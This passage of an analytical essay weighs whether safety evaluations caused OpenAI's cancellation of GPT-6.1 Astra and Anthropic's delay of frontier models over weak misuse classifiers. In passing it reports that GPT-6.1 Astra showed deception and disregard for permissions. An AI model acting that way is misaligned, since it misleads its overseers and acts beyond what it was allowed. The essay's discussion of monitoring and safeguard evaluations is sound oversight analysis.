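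The ratings in the new card are more useful. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and AI self-improvement. It still launched the model, so dangerous abilities alone were not enough to keep an Astra model off the market that autumn. This fits OpenAI's account that it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved rather than what it could do.

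The hypothesis that the evaluations were decisive passes the hoop test on timing, because OpenAI had the results before the planned launch. The specific and embarrassing faults, together with the sale of the sibling model, are close to smoking-gun evidence. There is about an 85% probability that the evaluations were decisive in stopping the October launch. Most of the remaining doubt is that OpenAI might have skipped this version anyway for commercial reasons.

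### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about slowing down AI development. In it he disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. He said the company did this because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes this passage and another in which Amodei said Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

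Johnson reports that the delay gives researchers six more weeks, and that Amodei might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Lotz (2026) is headlined *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, so the six weeks may apply to training as well as the launch. In the passages about the delay, Amodei did not publish the classifiers' scores, the standard they missed or the original launch dates.

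If Amodei's account is right, a safeguard evaluation was decisive. Classifiers that are good enough for one model may be too weak for a stronger one, because each request that gets past them can do more harm. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was public by 17 November, when OpenAI compared its new model with it. Having a current model to sell made it easier for Anthropic to hold back the next ones, though it did so just as OpenAI released a competing model.

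#### Policy aims as a rival motive

The essay provides the main rival explanation, that the delay was meant to set an example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would, among other things, require risk assessments and outside testing and slow the pace of frontier development. Amodei writes that Anthropic had taken voluntary steps "as a demonstration of our belief in these principles". He also describes a strategy called the Race to the Top, in which a company shows by example that responsible practices are possible so that competitors feel pressure to adopt them. Under this strategy, a delay has value even if the classifiers are good enough.

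The policy aim also predates the announcement. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, had already argued that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly. As recently as August, Anthropic had said that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. Between August and November, Anthropic's public position on slowing down changed and its models got stronger, and either change could have led to the delay.

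The two explanations predict different things about the delay.

| | The classifiers fell short | Anthropic wanted to set an example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What ends the delay | A successful retest | A fixed date, or a response from competitors or lawmakers |
| Who loses access | Mainly the general public | Probably everyone |
| When Anthropic decides | Soon after a poor result | Around the time of the policy campaign |
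| Publicity | Optional | Essential |

Anthropic's disclosures partly fit each explanation. Amodei tied the pause on general release to improving the classifiers, as one would expect if the result mattered. But the review is scheduled by calendar date, for January, and he announced the delay in an essay calling for legislation, less than a month after midterm elections in which, according to Johnson, a backlash against AI played a large part. The limit on internal use doesn't help decide between the explanations. Misuse classifiers mainly protect against outsiders, so Anthropic presumably restricted its staff for a different safety reason.

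Anthropic may have publicised the delay to set an example, even if it delayed the launch for another reason. Six weeks also seems too short for a real attempt to slow the field. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risks very small. Amodei opposes a general pause in development. Even a short delay could still serve as a signal.

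The policy aim may also have influenced the decision by raising the standard for safeguards. Amodei wrote of the standard that "we believe" more capable models require, so Anthropic decides how good the classifiers must be. In June it released Fable 5 with safeguards less precise than it wanted. A company that had since started campaigning for slower development might set a stricter standard in November, fail to meet it and sincerely report that its safeguards fell short. The test result would be decisive under that standard, but the policy aim would explain why the standard was so strict.

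A rough calculation shows that the public record is only weak evidence of whether the result caused the delay. Suppose Anthropic was equally likely to have launched on time with better classifiers or to have delayed anyway. Suppose also that, if the result was decisive, Amodei was twice as likely to give his specific and somewhat unflattering reason, but only three-quarters as likely to use the delay to support his proposals. The odds that the result was decisive are then 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Small changes in either estimate would bring the odds back to even.

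Better evidence may arrive soon. Anthropic's explanation will become more credible if it releases the models shortly after the classifiers pass a retest, especially on a date with no political significance. A release after exactly six weeks, with much the same classifiers, would support the policy explanation. Johnson reports that Anthropic has embedded evaluators from SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR. They may be able to confirm when the poor result arrived and what standard Anthropic had written down before it.

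### Which kind of evaluation was decisive

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's new models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation said to be decisive | Capability | Propensity | Safeguard |
| What the developer did | Slowed the launch and added safeguards | Cancelled the launch | Postponed the launches |
| Public standard | A written threshold | None | None |
| Planned launch date | Not public | October | Not public |
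| Was the result decisive? | Very likely for safeguards; about even for the date | Probably, about 85% | More likely than not, about 60% |

The different outcomes make sense given what each kind of evaluation measures. A high score on hacking tests is a warning, but it also suggests the model is good at difficult technical work, so the developer has a strong reason to keep the model and add safeguards. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, as Anthropic had eventually done with the successor to Mythos Preview. Capability results seem more likely to change who gets a model, and with what safeguards, than to stop a launch for good.

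Deception and disregard for permissions are faults in the model itself. OpenAI could have monitored GPT-6.1 Astra's actions, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, but monitoring wouldn't have made the model honest, and OpenAI describes it as a second layer of defence behind alignment. Repairing the model might have taken as long as finishing a better one. A propensity result can therefore lead a developer to cancel a launch, even if it reveals no new dangerous ability.

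Developers can often improve a classifier without retraining the model it protects, so a poor safeguard result is more likely to cause a delay than a cancellation. The delay should end when the safeguard passes a retest, which makes the hypothesis fairly easy to check later, as long as the company publishes the dates and doesn't lower its standard in the meantime.

The kinds of evaluation also depend on one another. GPT-6 Astra's hacking results led to the demand for stronger safeguards, and tests of those safeguards allowed OpenAI to release the model. If the safeguards had failed those tests, OpenAI's framework would have required it to wait longer. Anthropic's classifiers were inadequate only for models more capable than those it was already selling. With a weaker new model or better classifiers, Anthropic could have launched on time, unless it was going to delay for policy reasons anyway.
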